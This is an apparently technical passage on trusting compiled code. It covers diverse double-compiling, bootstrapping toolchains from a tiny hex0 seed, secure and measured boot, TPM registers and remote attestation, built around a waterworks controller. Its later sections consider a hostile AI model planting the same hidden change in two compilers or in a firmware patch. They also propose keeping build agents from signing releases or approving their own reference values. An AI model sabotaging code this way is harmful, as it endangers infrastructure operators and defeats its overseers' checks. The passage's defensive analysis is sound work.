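Wheeler suggests several ways of gaining that confidence without proving anything about $c_T$. The best candidate shares no code with the compiler under test and was never built using any version of it. A compiler that predates the tested one is a good choice, because its developers could hardly have prepared it to recognise a program that did not yet exist, but the tester has to be sure that the copy really is that old. It also helps to run the test on a different processor and operating system, and to reword the source code without changing its meaning. A comment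 by mjg59 (2022), under *Compiling Rust with GCC*, describes a more laborious route, which starts from a tiny assembler written in machine code and works up through a simple C compiler to old and then new versions of GCC.

$c_T$ may be too slow to use for everything, or it may lack features or produce code for the wrong chip. A better reason to use it only as a check is that replacing one compiler with another just changes which one everybody has to trust completely. When $c_T$ serves as a check, an attacker has to corrupt both compilers, and both corruptions must have exactly the same effect on the result. The attacker usually doesn't know which compiler the tester will choose, since the tester can decide years after the attack, use several compilers in turn, or write a private one. Wheeler points out that DDC reverses the usual situation, in which defenders have to close every hole while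 an attacker needs only one.

### Demonstrations

Nobody had publicly demonstrated DDC before 2005. Wheeler began with tcc, a small C compiler, and used GCC as the trusted compiler. He built tcc version 0.9.22 through a chain of earlier versions, so he had good reason to think it was clean. The compiler reproduced itself when it compiled its own source, but the first DDC comparison failed.

After much work he found two causes of the mismatch. First, tcc mishandled certain small negative numbers, which made some instructions longer than necessary. Second, it stored 10-byte numbers in 12 bytes without setting the last two, so those two bytes contained whatever was already in memory. He worked around both faults and got identical files. To check the original tcc, he then treated it as the next version after the patched one, read through the small difference between them, and compiled once more.

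Wheeler next tested DDC on a compiler known to be corrupted. The computer scientist Wolfgang Goerigk had written two small compilers for a dialect of Lisp, one correct and one containing a harmless trusting-trust attack. Both compiled a factorial function correctly, and both could reproduce themselves from the clean source code. But when given a dummy login program, the corrupted one substituted a different message. DDC, with an ordinary Lisp system as the trusted compiler, produced a result identical to the correct compiler and different from the corrupted one. When Wheeler listed the differences, they included code that looked for the login program, which a correct compiler does not need.

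Wheeler used GCC to test whether the method works at industrial scale. He first tried to check the copy of GCC that came with Fedora, a version of Linux, but failed because the Fedora project had not recorded enough about how it built that copy. He therefore built a fresh copy of GCC 3.0.4 and tested that, with Intel's compiler as $c_T$. He had to search for a suitable version because Intel's compiler could not easily compile several newer ones.

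The test also had to use a folder with the same name as the one in which he had built the original executable, because the executable contained that name. The build relied on an outdated form of a standard Linux command. The worst problem was with a library called libiberty. GCC's build is meant to recompile everything with the newly made compiler, but it reused the earlier result for this library, so the finished GCC contained code from two compilers. The documentation mentioned this only in passing, as a long-standing item on the to-do list. Once he forced the build to recompile the library, the test's two results were identical.

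The GCC test shows that DDC can handle a large compiler. It is not evidence that the copies of GCC then in use were clean, because Wheeler made the tested copy for the purpose. The test also left out the assembler and the linker, the tools that turn GCC's output into a finished executable. In both C tests, every mismatch had an innocent cause that took a long time to find. A utility that saw a mismatch in its vendor's compiler would probably need weeks of work to learn whether to worry, unless the difference was as blatant as the one in the Lisp compiler.

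As far as Wheeler knows, the first public use of diverse double-compiling by anyone else was on GNU Mes, a small C compiler used as a starting point for building a whole operating system. Its developers compiled it on three Linux distributions (Guix, Nix and Debian) with three major versions of GCC, and later with tcc, and got bit-for-bit identical results every time.

Wheeler welcomes this but thinks it adds only limited confidence. The three main tests all used GCC, and the three systems share many components, including the Linux kernel and the standard C library. A hidden change old enough to be in all three versions of GCC could have affected every result equally. The later test with tcc helps, but few details are available. Since then, a 2023 master's thesis by Niklas Rosencrantz has applied DDC to cryptocurrency software. Christensen, in *Diverse Double-Compiling in a CI/CD environment*,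 has worked on including DDC in the automatic building and testing that many software projects run after every change.

### Where the assumptions can fail

Like an independent rebuild, DDC leaves reviewers to check the source code itself, so a hidden change written into $s_A$ will pass the test. In 2016 programmers discovered that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was quietly adding telemetry calls, which collect usage data, to the programs it compiled. Wheeler cites this as something DDC would typically not detect. But a match makes reading the source code worthwhile, because the reviewer then knows that the compiler contains nothing that isn't in the source.

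Checking only the newest source code can miss a hidden change that appeared in one release and was removed in the next. Executables built in between could still carry its effects. Wheeler recommends running DDC on every release before anyone compiles with it, and examining every change to the source code rather than just the first and last versions.

The tester may also compare the wrong file. A corrupted operating system could present a clean copy of the compiler to the test and run a different one for the vendor's builds. The tester can prevent this by switching the machine off and reading its disk from another computer. The corruption may also be in the operating system, assembler or linker rather than the compiler. Wheeler addresses this by widening the definition of "the compiler" to include those programs, which means the test requires their source code as well.

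These assumptions usually go unproved in practice. Wheeler therefore admits that a successful test is closer to proof in a court of law than to mathematical proof. Each further test with a different $c_T$ strengthens the evidence.

For the tank, the first obstacle would be getting the compiler's source code. If the vendor uses a commercial compiler whose source code is secret, neither the vendor nor the waterworks can run DDC. The compiler's maker could give the source code to an outside body that runs DDC and publishes the hash of the executable that passed. The vendor would then only have to check that its own copy has the same hash. Because a pass would cover only the compiler, the vendor would still need an independent rebuild to show that this compiler produced the patch on the operator's memory card.

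### Comparison with N-version programming

DDC resembles N-version programming, an older idea with a poor reputation. Several teams write the same program independently, in the hope that the versions will fail on different inputs. All the versions run side by side, and the majority output is used. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in 1986 with a million inputs and found that separately written programs failed together more often than independence would predict. Different programmers get the same hard parts of a specification wrong.

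Wheeler argues that this barely weakens DDC. DDC only has to compile one fixed pair, $s_P$ and $s_A$, while N-version programming has to work on every input that might occur. DDC also takes no majority vote, so a single difference is enough to fail the test. Most importantly, DDC is meant to detect a deliberate change that reproduces itself, and two teams will not both write one by accident.

Knight and Leveson's result does apply if both compilers mistranslate the source code in the same way through an honest error, which DDC would then miss. Wheeler considers this unlikely in mature compilers, which have passed large collections of tests and routinely compile themselves. His definition of a trusted compiler excludes the possibility that somebody deliberately put the same change into both compilers. To support this assumption in the GCC test, he pointed out that Intel and the GCC project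 were separate organisations, so an attacker would have had to infiltrate both.

### Compilers written by AI

That kind of support is weaker if AI systems write compilers. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026) describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model that newer ones have since overtaken, wrote a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks for just under $20,000. The compiler could build a working Linux kernel for three types of processor.

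This could make DDC much more practical, because finding a suitable second compiler has always been one of the main difficulties, and writing one used to be a large project. At this price, a national laboratory could have its own and keep it secret. Many of the AI-written compiler's faults would not matter for DDC. It produces slow code, but $c_T$ does not need to produce fast code. *An LLM generated C compiler* (Jones, 2026) reports that it handles correct C well but is very poor at detecting incorrect C, which is not a serious handicap when the only input is the source code of a compiler that already works. Jones also found an optimisation that has no effect, although the source code contains a routine that is supposed to perform it. This is harmless in DDC too, but it shows that skimming the source code is an unreliable way to judge such a compiler.

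The compiler's independence from GCC is more doubtful. The demonstration used GCC's assembler and linker, and the compiler called GCC for one part of the Linux build for ordinary PCs. Wheeler's definition of $c_T$ includes all of these programs, so a tester who wanted to check GCC would have to replace them. Carlini also used GCC as the known-good reference during development. The agents compiled most of the kernel with GCC and the rest with their own compiler, then used the files that made the kernel fail to find their compiler's mistakes.

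The model had also learned from existing compilers. In *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM, describes the compiler's design as "LLVM-like" and writes that Claude effectively translated large parts of LLVM and GCC into another programming language. Wheeler advises against a trusted compiler whose source code shares an ancestor with that of the compiler being tested. The shared ancestry may be less of a problem here, because a trusting-trust corruption exists only in executables and a model that studied GCC's source code would not have come across it there. The model could well have picked up GCC's accidental bugs, though, which are the kind of shared failure that Knight and Leveson found.

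Diverse double-compiling is harder to rely on when one AI model wrote both the tested compiler and the trusted one, which can happen when two separate companies buy the same model. If that model is hostile, it could have put the same change into both compilers, so their coming from different companies is no longer a reason to believe they don't share one. This matters most when an AI agent also builds the executable, because it could then put the change there and leave the source code clean.

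Published work has applied diverse double-compiling (DDC) to AI-written code only indirectly. *Beyond Trusting Trust* (McDanel, 2025) treats the AI model as the counterpart of Thompson's compiler. Engineers can disassemble a compiler's executable, but nobody can reliably search a model's numerical weights for hidden behaviour. The paper proposes comparing the code that several independently trained models write for the same task. Like DDC, this relies on diversity, but it cannot use DDC's exact comparison because two models will rarely write identical code. Someone has to judge whether two different programs behave alike, and no general procedure can decide that. The proposal is therefore closer to N-version programming, and models trained on much the same code may well make the same mistakes.

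It seems unsettled whether two compilers written by the same model can count as independent. If an intruder altered only the tested executable after the model finished its work, DDC would still detect the change, because stage2 would no longer match the executable.

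## Building the toolchain from a small readable seed

The second compiler in diverse double-compiling (DDC) is also an executable produced by an earlier compiler, and its ancestry eventually leads back to a compiler that somebody supplied ready-made. *BOOTSTRAP*, a file that Debian distributes with GNU Mes, a set of tools for escaping this problem, compares the usual solution to a yogurt recipe that reads "add yogurt to milk". The GNU Mes developers and a few other groups instead start with a program of a few hundred bytes, short enough to check by hand, and build every later tool from source code.

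### Ready-made executables

Building the first package of a Linux distribution requires a working compiler, a linker and a C library. Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* that these come from the bootstrap seed, a set of ready-made executables. The seed's tools compile a first toolchain from source, which then compiles a better one. The finished system may contain no files from the seed, but it was still built indirectly with the seed's tools.

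*Debootstrapping without Archeology* (Courant, Lepiller and Scherer, 2022) distinguishes such seeds from bootstrap binaries, which are older executables of the compiler being built. An old copy of GCC used to compile a new GCC is one example. Thompson's attack passed from one bootstrap binary to the next, so a compiler built without one can't inherit the attack from an earlier version of itself. Its seed could still be corrupt, though, and most seeds are far too big to inspect.

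GNU Guix, a Linux distribution whose developers want to build everything from source, used to rely on a binary seed of about 250 MB that contained a command shell, the usual text and file utilities, GCC and the C library. The GNU Guix manual, in *The Full-Source Bootstrap*, calls auditing that much machine code "next to impossible".

### From 357 bytes to GCC

In 2023 the project replaced most of this with a 357-byte program. More than 22,000 packages are now built up from it, as Nieuwenhuizen and Courtès (2023) announced in *The Full-Source Bootstrap*.

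The program, called hex0, reads a text file of hexadecimal digits, ignores any comments, and writes out the corresponding bytes. Two digits make one byte, so the text "58" becomes the byte with that value, which an x86 processor (the type in most PCs) treats as an instruction to fetch a number from memory. The source code of hex0 is itself such a file, with comments explaining the instructions, and hex0 can turn it into a copy of itself.

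A corrupted program could also copy itself, so a successful copy alone proves little. But the translation is simple enough that a person can do it by hand, or with standard text tools on an unrelated computer, and compare the result with the seed. GNU Guix's developers therefore count the 357-byte seed as source code, even though it is also an executable.

The later stages each add a little convenience for the programmer:

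1. hex0 leads to hex1 and hex2, which let a programmer refer to a place in the program by name instead of counting bytes.
2. These lead to assemblers, which accept names for instructions instead of digits.
3. An assembler builds a very small C compiler, and this leads to M2-Planet, a compiler for a simple subset of C.
4. M2-Planet compiles GNU Mes, which can run a more capable C compiler called MesCC.
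5. MesCC compiles a modified version of tcc, the small C compiler on which Wheeler first demonstrated DDC.
6. With tcc and some old utilities, the chain reaches GCC 2.95.3 and then GCC 4.9.4, from which Guix builds current versions.

GNU Mes connects the hand-checkable tools to ordinary C software. It is a Scheme interpreter written in about 5,000 lines of simple C. M2-Planet supports too little of C to compile tcc directly, but it can compile Mes, which then runs MesCC, a C compiler written in Scheme, to build tcc. MesCC does not optimise the code it produces, but this hardly matters because it only has to build the next compiler. At a Bitcoin conference in 2020, Carl Dong called connecting hex0 to Mes the "holy grail" of this work.

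The detour through old versions of GCC is necessary because the current one is written in C++. Since version 4.8.0, released in 2013, building GCC has required a C++ compiler, and since 2018 building the standard C library has required Python. Nieuwenhuizen and Courtès had to recover a way of building the GNU tools that was common in the early 1990s but had since been largely forgotten. Courant and colleagues avoided this recovery work for the language OCaml by writing Camlboot, a series of new, simple implementations, each built on the one before. They checked the result with diverse compilation.

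In 2023, Guix still needed more than 357 bytes of ready-made code. It ran the first builds with a 25 MiB executable of Guile, another Scheme system, and a corrupted copy could have interfered with those builds. The executable is a tenth the size of the old seed but still far too large to read.

### A toolchain that starts from the shell

Laurent Huberdeau's master's thesis, *A fully reproducible C toolchain rooted on POSIX shell* (2026), starts from the shell, a program that carries out typed commands and that most computers already have. Most shells follow a standard called POSIX. The thesis presents pnut-sh, a C compiler that produces readable shell scripts instead of machine code. Because pnut-sh is written in C, it can translate itself into a script that runs on any POSIX shell.

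The script is too limited to compile tcc, so Huberdeau added a second compiler, pnut-exe, which produces machine code. According to udem-dlteam's *Pnut*, the project's documentation, the first script translates pnut-exe into another script, which then compiles pnut-exe into a much faster executable. That executable compiles a few utilities and tcc, and tcc recompiles itself several times before building GCC.

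The released script has 6,226 lines. According to udem-dlteam's *Releases*, someone compared every line with the original C source in about ten hours, and two different machines produced the same script. The comparison is evidence that the script corresponds to its C source. It doesn't show whether that source is harmless, but a few thousand lines are manageable to review.

A developer called aggi objected in GNU Guix's *IRC channel logs* (2026) that all the POSIX shells he knows of are C programs built with a C compiler, so starting from a shell brings back the circular dependence on a compiler that it was meant to remove. Huberdeau replied that programmers have written many shells independently, so a tester can run the bootstrap on several of them and compare the results, as in diverse double-compiling. This is a good answer if the shells' executables are independent as well as their source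 code. If GCC compiled all of them, a hidden change in GCC could affect every run, much as in the tests of GNU Mes that Wheeler found only moderately convincing. Because the script isn't tied to one type of processor, a tester could also run it on an old workstation or a computer with a different chip.

Huberdeau also reports that pnut reproduces the tcc executable made by live-bootstrap, a separate project that starts from the hex0 seed. This match is stronger evidence than several runs on similar Linux machines, because a hidden change would have to produce the same bits through two quite different build routes. It is not evidence about tcc's source code, which both routes share.

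The work is less complete than the Guix chain. When Huberdeau announced the thesis in February 2026, the route from the shell produced tcc only for 32-bit x86 Linux. By then he had submitted a demonstration of it to live-bootstrap. According to the project's documentation, work to extend its automatic script to tcc and GCC is ongoing.

### Corrupted tools other than compilers

In July 2026, Malka and colleagues showed that a corrupted build utility other than a compiler can also persist while a Linux distribution rebuilds itself from clean source code. The usual checks focus on the compiler, but this result shows that the other programs in the seed matter too.

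They explain why two of those checks miss the problem. Diverse double-compiling changes the compiler but not the other build utilities, so the corrupted utility alters both of the results being compared in the same way, and they still match. A rebuilder that starts from the same seed gets the same altered result, bit for bit. Reading the source code, the build instructions or the list of components doesn't help, because all of these are genuine.

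Wheeler's method allows for this in principle, since a tester may count every build tool as part of "the compiler". But the tester must then identify every program that affects the result and find an independent version of each.

Malka and colleagues point to bootstrappable builds as a way to address the root of the problem by reducing the number of opaque executables a distribution has to trust. They tested a version of NixOS, another Linux distribution, that started from about twenty ready-made programs, and their attacker could replace any one of them. A chain that starts from a few hundred bytes builds most of these utilities from source, with tools it has also built, so an attacker has no ready-made copies of them to replace. The attacker would have to alter either the seed, where a reader can check every byte, or the source code, where a reviewer at least has a chance of seeing the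 change.

NixOS's developers had already merged a bootstrap of this kind in January 2026, according to *A Full-Source Bootstrap for NixOS*, but Malka and colleagues tested a version that still used the old seed. They did not repeat the experiment with the small seed.

### What remains to be trusted

On the day of the merge, a NixOS developer wrote in *Nixpkgs Stdenv* (2026) that, besides source code, the distribution still needed x86 hardware with its firmware, a running Linux kernel, a program to carry out the build instructions, and the small seed. He added that live-bootstrap can remove the need for an existing kernel and build program, because it doesn't depend on an already installed operating system. *stage0 posix*, the documentation of the tools that follow hex0, describes the problem as solved down to the firmware and invites hardware developers to continue "all the way down to transistors".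 Nobody has done so, and a corrupted processor could defeat the whole chain, as it could defeat DDC.

In NixOS, the Rust and Go toolchains still start from prebuilt compilers. An independent Rust compiler exists, but in January it supported a version so old that developers would have had to build about 20 successive releases to reach the current one. A vendor that writes firmware in Rust would therefore lose much of the benefit of a bootstrapped C toolchain.

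A readable seed is useful only if people read it. Reading hex0 is a small job, and a waterworks that distrusts the developers could pay a specialist to do it. The source code above the seed is much harder to read. Mes and pnut are each a few thousand lines, but GCC has millions, and the chain contains several versions of it, some more than 20 years old. The field has too few people to have read all of this code. In 2023 Nieuwenhuizen and Courtès put the number of people in its main chat channel at about 100, up from two in 2017.

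Some of that source code now comes from AI systems. In May 2026, according to GNU Guix's *IRC channel logs*, a developer called siraben reported that he had used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to write a C compiler that could replace Mes. The compiler built tcc, then GCC 4.6 and finally GCC 15. He still planned to simplify and audit the source code.

A hostile model could hide a change in such a compiler, and starting from a small seed would not prevent it. But the change would be useful only if it carried over into the later tools. If the new compiler and Mes both lead to the same tcc executable, bit for bit, a change that only one of them makes can't have reached tcc. siraben did not report such a comparison. It would take little work and wouldn't require anyone to judge AI-written code, although it would be weaker if the same model had also written the other route.

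### Toolchains for controllers

The Guix bootstrap runs only on 32-bit and 64-bit x86 computers, and many controllers use ARM chips. But vendors compile firmware on a PC anyway, so they could bootstrap GCC there and use it to build a second GCC that produces code for the controller's chip.

Open embedded projects have so far concentrated on making the toolchain reproducible. OpenWrt, the router firmware project, offers a ready-made development kit so users don't have to build their own. Reproducible Builds, in *Building from source*, treats this kit as another product that has to be reproducible. Eclipse 4diac, which makes open software for industrial control, also aims for isolated and reproducible builds in its *4diac toolchain*. In Reproducible Builds' April report, the Civil Infrastructure Platform says it is interested in verifiable builds because critical systems stay in service for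 decades. All of this helps show that a toolchain came from the stated source code and tools, but it doesn't replace the executables that built the toolchain.

None of these projects covers closed-source compilers certified in one fixed version, which are common in control systems. Outsiders cannot build such a compiler from a seed because they don't have its source code. Its maker could, but might need a new certificate if the rebuilt compiler differed from the certified one by even a few bytes.

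If the tank's vendor uses a fixed version of GCC, it could keep the certified executable and use the bootstrapped toolchain only to check it. The bootstrapped compiler would serve as the trusted compiler in DDC, and a match would show that the certified executable corresponds to its source code. Because the version never changes, one match would cover every patch the vendor builds with that executable.

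To repeat the check in 2040, the vendor would have to store the seed, all the old source packages and the build instructions. Even a new chain can break over a small change. When a user tried a student's separate NixOS bootstrap early in 2026, it stopped at a mismatched hash because the author had changed the download address of one file.

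## Secure boot and measured boot

An independent rebuild can show that the firmware on the operator's memory card came from the right source code, but not that the tank's controller is running that firmware, because someone with access to the cabinet could have replaced it after the operator checked the card. Two protections act while a device starts, and a device can have both, either or neither. Under secure boot, each program in the start-up sequence checks the vendor's signature on the next one and refuses to run it if the signature is missing or invalid. Under measured boot, each program computes a hash of the next one, stores this hash (called a measurement) where later programs cannot overwrite it, and then runs the next program regardless. Secure boot makes the decision on the device, while measured boot leaves it to whoever reads the measurements afterwards, as D'Onghia and Lioy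 explain in *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026).

### A start-up step by step

In *CCP Secure-Boot Feature* (2023), Schweizer describes how a Siemens controller platform starts up. Siemens first used secure boot on this platform in a fire detection system.

1. When the power comes on, the processor runs code from its read-only memory (ROM), which nobody can change after manufacture. This code loads the first replaceable program, the boot container, and checks its signature with a key that the factory burned into fuses in the chip.
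2. The boot container loads the Linux operating system and checks its signature with a second key.
3. Linux finds the file system that holds the applications, checks its signature with a third key, and opens it. The applications can then start.

If a check fails, the controller reboots instead of going on.

In the first step, the root of trust is the ROM code and the fused key, because nothing on the device could detect a fault in either. The boot container and Linux also check signatures, but they are not roots of trust, since an earlier program has already checked them. The guarantee also holds only as long as the manufacturer keeps its private signing key secure, as *RTFM* (2024) notes of a similar sequence for small networked devices.

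Measured boot can follow the same path, but it needs different roots of trust. The root of trust for measurement is the first code that takes a measurement. It normally sits in ROM, and it has to be trustworthy because no earlier program measured it. The root of trust for storage keeps the measurements safe, and the root of trust for reporting signs a copy of them for an outside verifier. On most computers, a trusted platform module (TPM) does both the storing and the reporting. A TPM is a small secure processor, either a separate chip or a function inside the main processor, that protects its own secret keys and has 24 registers for measurements.

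### How a register keeps its record

Software cannot write a value into one of these registers. It can only hand the TPM a measurement, and the TPM then updates the register by a fixed rule:

$$\text{new} = H(\text{old} \,\|\, \text{measurement})$$

$H$ is a hash function such as SHA-256, and the two bars mean that the TPM joins the old value and the measurement end to end before hashing them. One register can therefore hold the record of many programs.

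A toy version with small numbers makes the rule easier to follow. Replace the hash with $(10 \times \text{old} + m) \bmod 97$, the remainder after dividing by 97, and start the register at 0. Suppose the boot container measures 12, Linux 35 and the applications 7:

$$10 \times 0 + 12 = 12 \rightarrow 12$$
$$10 \times 12 + 35 = 155 \rightarrow 58$$
$$10 \times 58 + 7 = 587 \rightarrow 5$$

The register ends at 5. If someone has altered Linux so that it measures 36, the register goes from 12 to 59 and ends at 15.

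The order of the measurements affects the result because the rule multiplies earlier measurements by ten again at every later step. The same three numbers in the order 35, 12, 7 end at 38. Recording the order is useful because each program measures only what starts after it, so a different order means that different software did the measuring.

The altered Linux cannot erase the 36, because the boot container recorded it before Linux ran, bringing the register to 59. Linux can only submit more measurements. Restarting the device resets the register, but the boot container then measures Linux again.

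In the toy version, though, Linux could submit 94 instead of 7 as the measurement of the applications. The register would then end at its usual value of 5, because 10 × 59 + 94 = 684, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 97. Anyone can find the 94 with school arithmetic, and with only 97 possible values, about one change in a hundred would go unnoticed by chance. A real hash function removes both weaknesses. SHA-256 has $2^{256}$ possible results, and nobody knows a practical way to find a measurement that produces a chosen result.

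No one can tell from a final value of 15 which program changed, so the device also keeps an event log, a list of the individual measurements, in ordinary storage outside the TPM. Someone checking the device applies the rule to the log's entries and compares the result with the register. If the altered Linux changed its own entry back to 35, the result would be 5, but the register would still hold 15.

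### What Linux systems record in practice

Replaying the log shows whether its entries are genuine, but not whether the system measured everything it ran. In *TPMSpy*, Lacko and Švenda (2026) compared what systems measure with what their documentation leads readers to expect. They ran each system in a virtual machine connected to a software TPM, and their program, TPMSpy, copied every command sent between the two. The method requires no change to the observed system, so it also works on closed products.

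The study mainly examined systemd, the program that starts services on most Linux distributions. It traced versions 245 to 258, released between 2020 and 2025, on NixOS, and started each one 1,000 times to check that the measurements and their order stayed the same. It also covered Ubuntu 24, Fedora 41 to 43 and Windows 11.

The event logs agreed with the traces on everything the logs covered. systemd's documentation was less reliable. Its boot program had been able to record the kernel's start-up options in TPM register 8 since 2016, but the documentation mentioned no use of the TPM until version 248, released in 2021. Anyone checking a machine that recorded these options would have had to track down an unexplained measurement. Version 251 then moved the measurement to register 12, so an ordinary update would have changed both registers on a healthy machine.

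On Fedora 43, with the kernel, its options and its first files bundled into one file, the documentation suggested that systemd would record the kernel options in register 12 and details of the file systems in register 15, but neither measurement appeared. A measurement of the disk encryption key appeared only after Lacko and Švenda switched it on, and even then it was not in the main event log. Measurements that systemd's services and the Linux kernel make later in the start-up go into two separate files, so a checker who fetches only the main log can't reproduce the affected registers and may reject a sound machine.

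These faults are untidy but not malicious, and a checker who knows about the extra files can work around that one. The study didn't include any controllers, but Siemens' platform and Phoenix Contact's PLCs also run Linux, and a vendor that assembles its own version could easily introduce similar differences. For the registers that record a computer's firmware, Lacko and Švenda found no documentation precise enough to test, so they could only compare the registers' values between boots.

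TPMSpy also can't detect a program that the system never measures, because no command reaches the TPM. If an AI system's patch to the start-up code drops one measurement, every device that installs the patch will produce the same shorter record, and the log and the registers will still match.

### What controllers offer

Secure boot came late to many PLCs. Siemens' *Missing Immutable Root of Trust in S7-1500 CPU devices* (2023) disclosed that models in one of the company's main PLC families had no unchangeable root of trust in their hardware. Someone with physical access could replace the start-up software and run any code. Siemens planned no fix for the affected devices and advised owners to lock the cabinets. By January 2025 it had listed 38 new hardware versions with secure boot, but owners must buy a new controller to get it. PLCs stay in service so long that some of the old ones will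 probably still be running in the late 2030s.

Newer products generally advertise secure boot. The distributor UED lists it for Siemens' small S7-1200 G2 controllers, and another distributor, ESE, lists it in a product profile for Rockwell's ControlLogix 5590. Rockwell Automation's *Requirements for System Integrity* describes a different safeguard, in which the company's update software checks the signature on a firmware file before sending it to the controller. This check protects the delivery, but it runs on another computer and does not verify what the controller later starts.

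A controller sold with "secure boot" may perform only a partial check at startup. Phoenix Contact's *Secure by default* lists secure boot as a standard function of its PLCnext controllers. The company's *IEC 62443-4-2 compliance list*, which goes through an industrial security standard point by point, calls it a "partial boot integrity check" of the operating system and firmware. The controller displays the result and writes it to a security log. On one model, the AXC F 2152, firmware rather than hardware performs the check, according to the company's *Security Profile*. A buyer therefore has to ask which parts the check covers, what performs it, and whether the controller stops when it fails.

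A TPM records only what the start-up software sends it, so its presence on a data sheet is not evidence of measured boot. Emerson's *PACSystems RX3i CPE400 and CPL410* lists both secure boot and a TPM, and Emerson lists both for its CPS400 safety controller too. Phoenix Contact's documentation for the AXC F 3152 explains that the device's TPM stores the certificate proving its identity. In Beckhoff's CX52x0 series, the TPM is a function of the main processor, and Beckhoff's *Enable TPM* states that it is off by default.

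Some industrial controllers have no TPM. Woltjen, Jakobi and colleagues, in *Trustworthy Secure and Measured Boot on a Raspberry Pi 4* (2026), studied the Raspberry Pi, a small computer whose industrial version several manufacturers build into their products. KUNBUS's Revolution Pi 4 includes a TPM, while Seeed's EdgeBox RPi 200 does not. The Raspberry Pi's own start-up program is closed-source and can check a signature but cannot use a TPM. The team therefore had it check the signature on U-Boot, an open-source start-up program, and had U-Boot measure Linux and the files it needs. The record of measurements starts only once U-Boot is running, so the operator has to rely on secure boot for everything before that.

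They also found two gaps in the Raspberry Pi's secure boot. An owner whose signing key leaks cannot replace it on devices already in use, and the device cannot reject an old version of the manufacturer's start-up program with a known flaw, because the old version's signature remains valid. Siemens' platform handles leaked keys better because it has room for four keys, and the company can revoke three of them. Woltjen and colleagues consider the Raspberry Pi's fuses safe enough for consumer products, but not for critical equipment that state attackers might physically access.

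*Mjolnir* (2026) describes another use of measurements, in which a chip designed as a root of trust derives secret keys from the hash of the firmware it is about to run. Modified firmware receives different keys, so it can't impersonate the original.

Independent research on PLCs has lagged behind the products. Of the 70 defences that López-Morales and colleagues reviewed, at most four concerned attestation, the main use for a measured-boot record. Bäckman, Oliver and Limonta reported in *Integrity Checking of Railway Interlocking Firmware* (2020) that railway operators test the signalling system that keeps trains apart before it enters service but do not actively monitor its integrity afterwards. They simulated such a system with measured boot and recorded its assignment of inputs and outputs as well as its firmware. In both this system and the tank's controller, a correct control program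 acts on the wrong signals if the firmware mixes up that assignment.

Secure boot and measured boot have both failed in practice. Researchers have found vulnerabilities in root-of-trust firmware and have shown that some TPMs can be made to hold a false record.

A fused key may also remain in use after its signature scheme stops being secure. D'Onghia and Lioy warn that a large quantum computer could forge the signatures in common use, and they recommend hash-based signatures for secure boot. On Siemens' platform, updates can replace the keys for the later boot stages, but the first check runs in ROM, so the vendor must choose a signature method before the device leaves the factory. Measured boot is easier to adapt because it only needs longer hashes.

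### The patch on the tank's controller

Suppose the AI system hid a change in the source code of the tank's patch and the vendor unknowingly signed the result. The controller finds a valid signature and starts normally. Measured boot records the hash of this firmware, and the register changes, as it would after any patch. In the toy example, the new firmware's hash is 36 instead of 35, and the register ends at 15. The vendor then announces 15 as the correct value for the patched version, so every controller with the hidden change matches it.

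Secure boot blocks firmware that isn't signed with the vendor's key. An intruder with a stolen key, or with an old signed version that still has the network flaw, can get past secure boot unless the device rejects revoked keys and outdated versions. Measured boot would record a different hash in both cases, but the waterworks would notice only if the controller reported its measurements to another computer that compared them with the expected hash. An independent rebuild of the patch could supply that hash.

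A waterworks controller that refuses to start and keeps rebooting can't switch the pump off at level H, so the wiring must stop the pump when the controller stops. Woltjen and colleagues stress that an industrial system must not shut down because of a false alarm. Siemens' platform keeps two copies of its start-up and system software for redundancy. An owner who fears outages more than tampering might prefer measured boot alone, but then altered firmware runs until somebody reads the record.

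Both protections also examine software only as it loads. An intruder who exploits a flaw in the running firmware may leave no trace in the measurements, and a pump controller can run for months without a restart. The control logic that the waterworks loads also goes unchecked if the check covers only the operating system and firmware, as in Phoenix Contact's description.

Siemens' signing procedure suggests a way to limit AI agents that build firmware. Its automatic build system signs test versions with developer keys, which controllers in the field reject. Only a few authorised people can sign a release. They replace the signatures on an image that has already passed its tests and leave every other bit unchanged. An agent confined to the build system could not put firmware into the field on its own, and someone rebuilding the firmware could compare everything except the signatures with the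 version the engineers tested.

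## Remote attestation of controllers

The waterworks needs to check a controller's measured-boot record from outside the controller, because altered firmware could show the expected value on the controller's own web page whatever the register held. In remote attestation, the controller sends another computer a signed report of the software it runs. A protected part of the controller that the firmware can't reach signs the report.

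### The exchange

*RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out a common vocabulary for attestation. It was published through the Internet Engineering Task Force, which standardises internet protocols. The attester is the device that reports, the verifier is the computer that checks the report, and the relying party is whoever acts on the result. For the tank, these could be the PLC, a server in the control room and the operator on duty.

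Suppose the patched PLC has a TPM whose register holds 15, as in the toy example.

1. The verifier picks an unpredictable number, called a nonce, and sends it to the PLC. Say it is 7301.
2. The TPM signs the nonce and the register value together, using a secret key that never leaves it. The PLC sends back the signed pair (7301, 15) and its event log.
3. The verifier checks the signature with the matching public key and checks that the nonce is the one it has just sent. It then compares 15 with the reference value, the value it expects from approved software.

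If somebody has replaced the firmware, the register no longer holds the expected value and the comparison fails. A report signed with any key other than the device's fails the signature check. D'Onghia and Lioy explain that without the nonce, an intruder could answer with a genuine report that the device had signed before the intrusion.

The nonce shows only that the TPM signed the report after the verifier asked for it. The measurements may be much older. For example, a pump controller that last started in March will answer a request in November with a new signature on measurements from March.

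Birkholz and colleagues describe the reverse arrangement, in which critical infrastructure equipment accepts commands only from computers that have passed attestation. The tank's PLC could then refuse a new value for H from an engineering station with altered software, but it would need a trusted verifier to check the station's report.

### Where the reference value comes from

The comparison is only as reliable as its reference value, and the vendor in the example unknowingly published 15 for a patch containing a hidden change. Birkholz and colleagues also warn that an attacker who can edit the reference values or the verifier's rules defeats the whole process. An AI agent that builds firmware should therefore not be able to update the list of approved values, since it could then approve its own work.

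The manufacturer usually supplies reference values, but anyone who can rebuild the firmware can calculate them. *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (2026) describes a demonstration in Amazon's cloud in which one isolated program calculated the expected measurements of another. The build fixed every component by its hash and used a reproducible toolchain, so the calculated values matched those recorded when the second program was built. The demonstration did not include the rest of the attestation exchange.

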